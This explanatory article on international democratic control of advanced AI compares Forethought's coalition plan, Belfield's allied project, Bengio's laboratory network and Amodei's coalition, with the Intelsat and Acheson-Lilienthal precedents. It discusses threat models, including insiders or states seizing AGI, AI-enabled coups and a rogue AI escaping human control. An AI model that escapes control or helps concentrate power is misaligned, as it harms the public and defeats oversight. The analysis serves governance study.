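# International democratic control of advanced technology: whether it could prevent seizure and undemocratic use

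## What the question asks, and the ways control could be lost

International democratic control of advanced technology is the idea that several states should jointly develop or hold the most powerful new technologies under democratic rules, so that no criminal group, company, political faction or single government can use them to dominate everyone else. Earlier versions of the idea concerned nuclear energy and satellite communications, while current versions concern artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems more capable than any that exist today.

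Many of these proposals centre on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Some people use the term for much less capable AI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person or organisation across nearly all fields. Forethought's note tentatively favours an AGI project that several governments would sponsor and meaningfully oversee. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had proposed a looser arrangement, a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. They would run mostly on public money and build AI to defend people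 against dangerous AI.

### What there is to seize

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough specialised chips can run the model. These chips supply computing power, or compute. Developers need a great deal of it to train a leading model, and more to serve that model to millions of users.

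Such a technology can be seized in several ways. A thief can copy the model's weights. Because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft and cannot take the copy back. A government can send police or soldiers into the data centres. Someone can also gain authority over what the developers train the model to do and whose orders it follows, which transfers control without moving any files or chips.

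Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses why this might matter more than the theft of any other valuable thing. It starts from the fact that somebody has to decide what an AGI should aim at, and whose word is final when its written rules are unclear. By default that would be the governing board of whatever project builds it. If AGI then sped up AI research so much that the project reached superintelligence well ahead of everyone else (an "intelligence explosion"), it argues, the project could automate most of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm rivals and stop others from following. Whoever controlled the project would in effect govern the world.

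Forethought calls this speculative, and each step could fail. Bottlenecks may slow progress, or competitors may catch up within months. But control of AI would be worth fighting over even without an intelligence explosion. Bengio points to governments that could use AI for surveillance, policing and weapons to tighten their hold on power.

### Who holds advanced AI now

Private companies, most of them American, hold this technology. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates each company's compute in "H100-equivalents" in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One Nvidia H100 chip counts as 1, and a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI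 0.6 million, by these estimates. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

A country's share of world compute depends on whether one counts the chips its companies use, the chips they own, or the chips located there. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Companies can also own chips located in other countries. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and its older count of the performance of AI computing clusters.

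| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by the country where it ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute by owner | end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest companies alone) | just over 5% |
| Performance of AI computing clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The rows measure different things, so the last column does not show a decline from 15 to 5 per cent. The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled into China and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and the median estimate would make up roughly a third of all Chinese compute. On every measure, though, the United States leads by a wide margin, and the rest of the world together holds little.

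Any fixed stock of AI chips also quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's total. The amount of new AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales kept to that pace, an international body that took over every existing chip but acquired no more would hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity in about a year.

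Control over a leading model is already split. Anthropic trains its Claude models, Amazon and Google own most of the chips that Anthropic uses, and the US government has legal power over all three companies. A joint project would need some control over the weights, the chips and the territory.

### Four ways to lose control

**Outsiders steal or copy the technology.** Intruders could steal the weights. Outsiders can also copy a model without taking its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from Claude. In September three US security agencies named six China-based companies in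 a joint warning about the same practice, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The accusers are competitors and a rival government, and the volume of copying does not show how much capability it transferred. But a developer that sells access to a model exposes part of its value to copying even if the weights are never stolen.

**Outsiders build their own.** In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model not far behind the American leaders. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that, according to a senior White House official, Moonshot had almost certainly trained it on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's engineers, so the case may involve both copying and building. Access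 to chips remains the main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply 16,000.

A rival state's model may spread beyond that state, since several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor have built such "open-weight" models into their systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated with a second committee, found much of this use hard to track. Criminal groups can download the same files, though how much that matters depends on how far freely available models trail the best ones.

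**A small group inside takes over.** This is usually called capture. Forethought imagines a private company that builds AGI. If the AGI obeys the chief executive, the result is probably rule by one person. If it instead obeys the company's governance structure, the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator in practice. A joint project would also have a director, senior engineers and security staff, any of whom might try the same. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of the human supporters it would once have needed.

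**A member state takes over, or turns lawful control to undemocratic ends.** Forethought's plan for a project led by the United States includes a hypothetical case in which Washington takes full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. The plan would put half of the data centres on American soil, and would guard against a takeover by giving every founding member access to switches that shut them down. But a government may not need force. The plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and settles most questions by simple majority, so Washington could decide those questions alone within the rules, though deployment and the release of weights would need a larger majority. A government that joined as a democracy also may not remain one. Bengio wants several democracies involved so that if one fell, the others would still have AI of comparable power.

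These dangers need separate treatment because a defence against one can worsen another. Placing data centres in many countries makes it harder for any one government to seize them all, but it also gives thieves more places to try, and Forethought lists the greater difficulty of information security among the drawbacks of an international project. Rules that confine the most dangerous work to a few laboratories keep it from outsiders, but Bengio warns that they may give the people in charge of those laboratories too much power.

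A rogue AI, one that escapes human authority altogether, is a further danger. Unlike the other four, it would leave no person in control. It still matters for the design of an international body, because haste and secrecy could make such an accident more likely.

### Three senses of "democratic"

A body can be democratic because democratic states run it. Forethought and Bengio mostly mean this when they speak of a coalition or group of democracies. This sense of "democratic" covers how each member governs itself, but not how the members treat one another.

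A body can also be democratic because its members decide by fair voting, but what counts as fair is open to dispute. Forethought estimates that one vote per country would give citizens of about a hundred small states at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. One vote per person would give more power to whichever country grew its population fastest, which could become easy if digital minds counted as citizens. Forethought therefore prefers fixed, weighted votes, and its plan gives the eight founding members other than the United States 15 per cent of the votes between them. A Canadian or a Korean might reasonably ask whether that split is fair or just a concession to get the United States to join.

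Finally, a body can be democratic because it answers to the people its decisions affect, whether or not their governments belong to it. Bengio sees the essence of democracy as everyone having a voice, with power spread out and subject to checks. Forethought concedes that its own list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding alone.

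Suppose ten elected governments jointly control an advanced AI system. Under voting rules they all accepted, they secretly decide to use it to read the private messages of people in other countries. The vote is fair, but the people under surveillance had no say, do not know what is happening and have no court to turn to. The members' own voters cannot punish their governments for a decision they do not know about. Even perfect security for the model weights would not prevent this, because nobody has stolen anything and no member has betrayed the others.

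A body that gave every state one vote could fail in a different way. It would treat states equally, but dictators might cast many of the votes, and a dictator's vote is weak evidence of what the people under him want. Whether international control would prevent "undemocratic use" therefore depends partly on whether "democratic" means that states have an equal say or that decisions reflect what people want. People who seem to disagree about institutions sometimes disagree about this definition instead.

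### Building, inspecting and forbidding

Proposals for international control also differ in what the international body would do. In some, the body would build the technology. Writers usually compare this effort to the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers the model of Intelsat, the organisation that several governments founded to set up and own a global satellite communications system, because AGI would probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones.

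Others would let companies or states build the technology and have the international body inspect them. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, argues for this in *AI race needs a brake pedal* in The Korea Times. He wants checks against covert development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and joint monitoring of incidents, followed by binding rules. He also wants smaller powers to pool their computing budgets in a "CERN for AI", partly so that they earn a place among the inspectors.

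An international body could also prohibit AI development. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists proposals for temporary and permanent pauses, and for licensing, which permits development only on conditions and so combines inspection with prohibition. Forethought's project would also combine functions. It would build AGI, while its members would ban the most advanced training runs anywhere else, and that ban would achieve little unless someone could check that countries obey it.

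The choice changes which dangers matter most. A body that builds the technology gathers weights, chips and expertise in one organisation, where thieves, insiders or member states could take them. An inspectorate need not hold any weights, but it would learn a lot about other people's facilities and could do nothing if the owners refused it access. A complete ban would leave no lawful project to capture, but its success would depend almost entirely on finding secret ones.

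### The positions and the disputed points

Supporters of joint control disagree about which states should be members. Some want a coalition of democracies, which they expect to be easier to form and less vulnerable to authoritarian influence. Others want a body open to all states, whatever their form of government, because they think a smaller group would lack legitimacy and might provoke the states it excluded.

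Opponents of a joint project also disagree with each other. Some prefer several competing developers under common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and states that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Others want a single national government to run the project, to avoid the delays and leaks of a committee of states. A third group wants nobody to build the technology, at least for now.

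The same questions apply to all of them. Could a small group inside the organisation take control of it? Could one member state do so, by force or by lawful means? Could the organisation prevent theft of the technology, and would that matter if outsiders can build their own? Would the organisation be accountable to the people it affects, including those whose governments have no seat? And could governments agree on such a body before somebody builds the technology without one?

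## The case for a coalition of democracies

Supporters of a coalition expect governments to end up in charge of advanced AI even if a company builds it first. A government has far more force than any company on its territory. It can monitor the company's work and, once it sees how powerful the company is becoming, take over or threaten to. Forethought expects the resulting government project to be set up hastily and without foreign partners. If that is right, the realistic choice is between control by one government and control by several, and it would be better to design a joint project in advance.

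The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most detailed design, Forethought's plan of January 2026 for a single project with the United States as its largest shareholder. Other supporters want looser arrangements. Bengio proposes a network of laboratories, and Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, an American project that consults its allies. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants democracies to stay ahead of their rivals but does not ask them to share a laboratory.

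### Why democracies, and why more than one

Bengio argues that democracies would handle dangerous AI more safely than dictatorships, while preserving more freedom. A dictator can decide quickly, but he tends to act too confidently on a single reading of events, and nobody can correct him. He is also likely to care more about keeping power than about risks to everyone else. Democratic governments have to weigh several readings before they act, which Bengio compares to a statistical method that combines all plausible hypotheses instead of picking one.

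Democracies do not always make decisions openly. As Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the United States paid for the first atomic bombs partly through an account kept secret from Congress, the Cabinet and the Vice President. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no say in the decisions. A single democracy can therefore run a secret programme much as a dictatorship would, so the argument for a coalition depends on its members restraining one another.

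MacAskill gives two reasons to expect this restraint. Each government would fear that another might use the project against it, so each would insist on checks before joining. And few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so requiring several of them to agree is much safer than relying on whoever holds office in a single country.

A simple calculation illustrates the second reason. Suppose each leader independently has a 10 per cent chance of having such ambitions. A country acting alone then runs a 10 per cent risk. If nine countries decide by majority with equal votes, at least five would-be dictators have to be in office at once, and the chance of that is about 0.09 per cent. But leaders in allied countries may turn authoritarian together, because the same economic shock or political movement can affect all of them. Votes in MacAskill's plan are also far from equal, so the coalition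 doesn't provide this protection on questions that the United States can decide alone.

Belfield adds that a national leader could prepare a surprise attack with advanced AI and tell almost nobody, whereas the leaders of a joint project would first have to persuade several governments and companies. Rivals would know this and would have less reason to fear the project or strike at it. But Belfield also cites the intelligence that the United States shares with its closest allies as evidence that they can keep secrets. If they can, they could also hide misuse of the technology.

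Forethought argues for limiting the coalition to democracies even if more members would bring more restraint. One reason is that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion increases it roughly tenfold. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

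The survey only weakly supports a closed group. Governments would vote in either arrangement, and 31 per cent is a large minority in countries that are supposed to guard against dictatorship. The number of people represented also does not show how a coalition would treat the billions it leaves out.

A coalition might also be able to develop AI more slowly. When several developers are closely matched, each one that pauses to test a system risks falling behind. MacAskill thinks a single project with a clear lead could pause for months during an intelligence explosion, ban particularly dangerous uses and secure the model weights more easily. In his view, most of the benefit of an international project comes from having a monopoly on AGI development and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

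### MacAskill's plan, step by step

Forethought's plan ranks political feasibility above both the monopoly and preventing one country from controlling superintelligence, which is why it gives the United States so much.

A small group of democracies other than the United States would first form a bloc to bargain with Washington together. Once they and the United States had an agreement, they would invite the rest of the world to join. The nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is also essential to that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China and Taiwan could both buy shares, Taiwan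 under the name Chinese Taipei. "Coalition of democracies" therefore describes only the founders, because a dictatorship that bought shares and obeyed the rules would also have votes.

**Money and shares.** The founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and all members would earn a return on what they put in.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
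| Countries in good standing (half divided equally among countries, half by population) | 10% |
| Later members, sold in stages | 23% |

Selling the last portion in stages would help pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could buy non-voting shares for the profits. The plan's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so a non-member country would presumably receive income from the reserved tenth but have no vote.

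A simple majority would settle most questions, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty omits the requirement for founders' consent, and this omission greatly affects how far the allies could restrain Washington.

Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and changing the treaty. They also include setting limits on the written principles that the AI must follow, and MacAskill wants those limits to rule out loyalty to any single country or person. Under the bargain Forethought describes, the allies get real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States runs everything else from day to day. The aim is to win American consent and avoid bureaucracy.

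The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to build the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Governments could speed this up by promising to buy chips years ahead, commissioning power stations and waiving planning rules. The founders would have access to the shutdown switches and, if the technology allows, would jointly hold the keys to the encrypted weights.

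MacAskill accepts that all this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks more control over when development stops and starts would be worth it, because he expects far more safety work to be possible once AI systems can do research themselves. His argument assumes that the members would use their lead to slow down. The draft treaty calls for a policy that ties further development to safety conditions, but leaves the members to agree on its content later.

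The draft treaty restricts AI training outside the project less strictly than the blanket ban in MacAskill's summary. It sets a limit of 10²⁷ calculations, about fifty times the amount Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A member could train a larger model if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The project could change the limit as training methods improved.

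The exception fits the purpose of the ban. Automated AI research would drive an intelligence explosion, so a large model for weather or medicine would threaten the monopoly less. But inspectors would have to tell from the training process which abilities a model was acquiring, and, as Belfield points out in another context, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

If a country outside the project verifiably kept to the training limit and did not attack members, by cyber attack or otherwise, it would receive part of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes these benefits would give outsiders less reason to steal model weights or start a race of their own. Only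 members could buy the most advanced chips, which would also keep outsiders from building a rival.

The treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill took this feature, like most of the design, from a satellite organisation of the 1960s.

### The satellite precedent

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global system of communications satellites. The United States led in this technology and could have built the system alone. According to Forethought's history, it chose partners to win over developing countries, and because a system built by the telephone company AT&T would have mainly served rich ones.

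Congress created a private company called COMSAT in 1962 to work with other countries on a communications satellite system. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded the organisation that became Intelsat. The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave signatories ownership of the satellites and votes in proportion to their contributions to the cost, then estimated at 200 million dollars. The founders based these shares on estimates of international telephone traffic. The United States, which used the most, began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and COMSAT managed the system.

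The governing committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority could decide most matters, but fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 percentage points of votes beyond those of the largest member. The United States, as the largest member, therefore had a veto over these decisions but needed allies to pass them. For budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so the United States could pass these decisions with their support even if the European members voted together against them. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

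The 1964 terms capped newcomers' combined share at 17 per cent, which according to Forethought kept the American share just above half. In return, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent rules, open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, under which all parties could help set policy. The founders hoped to have them in force by January 1970.

The permanent rules took effect three years late, on 12 February 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series published them as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Each participant's investment share was now based on its use of the satellites. The agreement divided power among an assembly of member states, a meeting of investors, a board of governors and an executive staff. According to Forethought's history, each state had one vote in the assembly, the rules capped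 the American vote at 40 per cent, and COMSAT handed over management during a transition that ended in 1979.

MacAskill borrows several features from Intelsat: the small group of founders, votes tied to investment, extra safeguards for a list of important decisions, the use of private contractors and the promise to renegotiate. Intelsat's history supports the promise to renegotiate. The United States, the dominant member, accepted a smaller share on a timetable it had agreed in advance, even though the 1964 treaty stayed in force until its replacement was ready and it could have gained by stalling. The organisation also worked, achieving global coverage in 1969 and keeping a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade.

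But the reasons for American restraint may not apply to AGI. In 1964, the American lead was widely expected to shrink as other countries learned to build satellites, so Washington traded later influence for control of the early decisions. If AGI speeds up AI research, the leading country's advantage could be greatest when the terms are renegotiated. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose dominance is growing may be less willing to make such a trade.

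Intelsat also managed a much less dangerous technology. Nobody could use a telephone satellite to overthrow a government or disarm a rival. Armed forces built separate classified systems, so the satellite technology that states most wanted to control remained outside Intelsat. Forethought concedes that AGI will matter more to armed forces and that leading AI is in private hands, whereas the American government developed much of the early satellite technology and held a monopoly on launchers. But today's allies have more leverage in one respect, because the United States needs chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, while in 1964 it depended on no ally's technology.

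### What MacAskill concedes to the alternatives

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill compares a coalition project with three alternatives, including a purely American government project. He expects a coalition to limit any one country's power, enjoy more legitimacy and share benefits more formally than the American project would. By combining its members' resources, it might also gain a longer lead and face less pressure to develop dangerous weapons. But it would be more bureaucratic, and each additional government would make its secrets harder to keep. It could also fall behind a competitor or, through incompetence, let AI escape human control.

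A joint project and regulated private companies are more evenly matched. A monopoly would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with unsafe systems, and governments could provide better security. But MacAskill lists "concentration and abuse of power" and less innovation as drawbacks of his own project in this comparison. Power is already divided when several companies operate under a working government, and a joint project would merge those companies. His preference for a joint project is easier to defend if he and his colleagues are right that a government would seize a private AGI project anyway. If governments would instead regulate the companies and leave them in place, the joint project would create a concentration of power that did not exist before.

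He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be less feasible, more likely to make concessions to authoritarian states, and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. He concedes that it would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a war.

MacAskill calls the coalition the most desirable feasible option but says that he is not confident. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to work out how to make AI do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because a first developer with only a modest lead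 is less of a threat, and a long pause is less necessary if companies make their systems safe for commercial reasons. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

### An American project with allies

Belfield leaves more of the decisions to the United States. He thinks that consensus, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by funding would each risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He considers it more likely that the United States would decide and then notify or consult its partners. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States developed with allies through a private main contractor. Partners fell into three tiers according to how much they paid, and their tier determined their access to the technology. The programme also became notorious for delays and rising costs.

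The AI project would start with one pilot training run and grow if the run succeeded. Its computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Belfield would allow private training runs, but chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, so private developers would have to join it or use older chips. He excludes rivals such as China from membership because of the risk of espionage, although they might be able to inspect the project under an arms-control agreement.

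Belfield relies on publicity and the partners' freedom to leave as safeguards against misuse. Such an expensive project would provoke debate in several countries, and partners would want to see evidence before they paid for the next stage. If the US government acted in ways most of them opposed, they could withdraw. He also calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

An ally's threat to withdraw is strongest while the project still needs foreign money, researchers and chips. An ally that left after the main training run could withhold future contributions, but the finished model and the computers would remain in the United States. Allies that wanted lasting influence would therefore have to secure it at the start, and MacAskill's proposed votes and shutdown switches are meant to do that.

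Belfield ranks the allied project above both a private and a national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He places it behind a national project on security and last of the three on feasibility. He offers these judgements as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio starts from a different task, defending against rogue AI in case regulation fails or comes too late. He calls this a plan B in his summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*. The laboratories would have to build very capable systems, because he doubts that people could otherwise stop an AI more intelligent than themselves. The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep much of it secret, so that an attacker could not study the defences.

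He wants the laboratories to be non-profit because investors would push for market share, and a laboratory competing for customers has reason to hide its discoveries. He also wants them to be independent of the governments that fund them, because a government might use the technology against other countries or its opponents at home. Several democracies would therefore negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. Safe and useful by-products, for example in medicine, would go to universities and companies.

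The main protection is having several laboratories. Bengio wants to avoid a single point of failure, where one accident or takeover would decide everything. Having several laboratories would guard against accidents as well as one member's fall into dictatorship. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, the others could resist it with systems of at least equal ability.

That protection lasts only while the laboratories remain roughly equal. A laboratory that kept an important discovery secret could pull ahead, so Bengio makes sharing part of the design. A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety and governance standards and perhaps pool some of their computing power. It would also work with a globally representative body, linked to an institution such as the United Nations, that would set safety standards for all countries. The more computing power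 the umbrella organisation controlled, the more it would resemble the single strong authority that Bengio wants to avoid. He says that its governance must prevent capture by commercial or national interests, but does not specify voting rules or an enforcement procedure.

### Amodei's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies stay ahead in AI by securing their supply of chips, scaling up quickly, and denying their adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported it. He hoped that even hostile governments would eventually decide they were better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. MacAskill would treat non-members with a similar mix of rewards and exclusion, but Amodei describes no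 common laboratory, shareholding or voting system.

This leaves open what would stop a member of the coalition from misusing its lead. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracies should use AI to defend themselves except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He thinks no democracy should use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own people, and he wants strict safeguards on fully autonomous weapons. He also names AI companies, including his own, as a possible source of abuse.

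Dealing with misuse by a democracy would thus fall mainly to its own laws, courts and public opinion. These have the advantage of already existing, whereas a treaty organisation would have to be founded. But a would-be dictator attacks them first, and Amodei gives the allies no vote or switch to intervene with if those institutions fail. Amodei also heads a leading American developer, and controls on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors, so he has a commercial interest in part of the strategy, whatever its merits.

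### One project or many

MacAskill and Bengio both want several democracies to be involved, and both fear a dictator with superhuman AI. They disagree about whether a monopoly or a balance of power is safer. MacAskill's project relies on internal restraints. Governments vote, and shared keys and switches are meant to stop any member that ignores the result. Anyone who defeated these restraints would face no comparable rival. In Bengio's network, an attacker who captured one laboratory would still face the others, but each laboratory would be a separate target for thieves, and accidents could happen in more places.

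A project can place computers in several countries and still be a single project rather than a network. MacAskill's data centres would be spread among the founders, but one organisation under one board would own them all. Belfield also considers spreading the work across countries, but expects this to cost more, weaken security and make secret training runs harder to rule out. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when researchers divided the work this way. Bengio's laboratories could avoid this slowdown, since each could train its own model, but they would repeat one another's most expensive work.

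The two sides also disagree about competition. Bengio expects faster progress from laboratories that try different methods and share their results, as academic researchers do. Belfield admits that merging perhaps four leading projects into one would reduce the variety of methods. MacAskill accepts this loss because rivals find it hard to slow down together. A network could pause only if every laboratory agreed and could check that the others had stopped.

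Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI might improve itself. If a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, equality among laboratories would be fragile. A project able to pause would then be very valuable, but it would also be the most dangerous organisation in the world to lose control of. If progress were slower, other laboratories would have time to catch up with one that had gone wrong, and MacAskill's monopoly would have fewer benefits to justify its risks.

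Bengio's network also depends on AI systems being able to protect people from other systems of equal ability. This may be possible for cyber attacks, because defenders can use AI to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers look for. It is less certain for biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine may take months after a single successful release. The larger the share of the danger that comes from attacks that are this slow to defend against, the stronger the case for having very few holders of the technology, even among democracies that trust one another.

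## The case for a body open to all states

A disease that terrorists design with AI's help could spread to every country, whether or not its government belongs to a coalition of democracies. An AI system that escaped human control would not stop at the coalition's borders either. Supporters of a body open to all states therefore want rules that apply wherever such a disaster could start. They also expect states to obey rules more readily if those states helped write them.

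### The argument against a closed club

Jordan Ryan makes this case against Amodei in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that governments be able to block or reverse the release of a powerful model if independent testers found unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Ryan welcomes this because AI companies had until then mostly asked for transparency. But at the international level, Amodei again relied on a coalition of democracies and treated participation by all countries as a long-term hope.

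Ryan objects that the coalition would inspect only countries that already trust one another, while the danger might lie elsewhere. He also doubts that the rest of the world would cooperate with rules it had no part in making. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to hand out. Yet many are especially exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their critical infrastructure has weak cyber defences and their economies depend on a few digital platforms.

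A coalition that excludes some states may also provoke a race, as MacAskill concedes in the case of China. Amodei wants the coalition to gain military superiority, so a government outside it has to assume the members could use their lead against it. That government could accept its position, or it could try to build the technology itself, steal it or sabotage the coalition's work.

The strongest version of the argument is that the excluded states would be both the most motivated to build dangerous systems in secret and the hardest for the coalition to monitor.

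This is a good argument for rules that cover everyone, but it doesn't follow that every government needs a vote. Under MacAskill's proposal, countries outside the project would get money and security guarantees in return for obeying a limit on training, and some might accept. Membership also wouldn't end the temptation to race, since a state could join a universal body and still run a secret programme.

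Chinese institutions often make the case for universality too. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which has mostly Chinese contributors but a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It argues that no single country's regulations can contain a technology that crosses borders so easily, and that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading. China would benefit from an end to those controls. The chip shortage at Liang Wenfeng's DeepSeek suggests that they do hold Chinese developers back, but they do not let other countries see what happens inside Chinese laboratories.

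### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The most serious attempt to put a dangerous technology under universal control began a few months after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. On 24 January 1946 the United Nations (UN) passed its first resolution, which created a commission to deal with atomic energy. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the commission's permanent members were the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union, China and Canada.

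The American government needed a position to take to the commission, so a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work one out. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They did not have to argue for international control as such, because the United States had already committed to seeking it.

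The consultants rejected the obvious solution, which was to let each country develop atomic energy and send inspectors to check that nobody made bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants can serve a power programme or a weapons programme, and much of the work is the same until a late stage, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. They would also have to understand the technology as well as the people they were inspecting did, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as police. Countries would still compete for uranium and expertise, each preparing for the agreement to break down.

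They proposed instead to take three activities they considered dangerous away from national governments altogether: mining the raw materials, producing material that could fuel a bomb, and making the weapons. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the production plants and do its own research, including research on explosives, so that nobody else could surprise it. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and operate small research reactors under licence.

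Ownership made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or build an enrichment plant, then any national mine or plant was a violation, and nobody would need to prove what its owner planned to do. The consultants hoped that discovering one would give other countries enough time to respond.

A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government did this, the other countries would have similar facilities within their own borders and would not be at a disadvantage. Bengio's network of laboratories relies on the same kind of balance.

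The plan depended on a line between safe and dangerous activities that was less firm than it seemed. The consultants had suggested that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in a form of the same element that would make it useless for bombs. Newspapers took this to mean that science had solved the problem. General Leslie Groves gathered leading scientists from the bomb project to assess how much safety denaturing provided, and within two weeks of the plan's publication the State Department had to issue a clarification (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). The scientists considered denaturing useful as one part of a system of control but insufficient by itself, since a country with the right plant could reverse the process.

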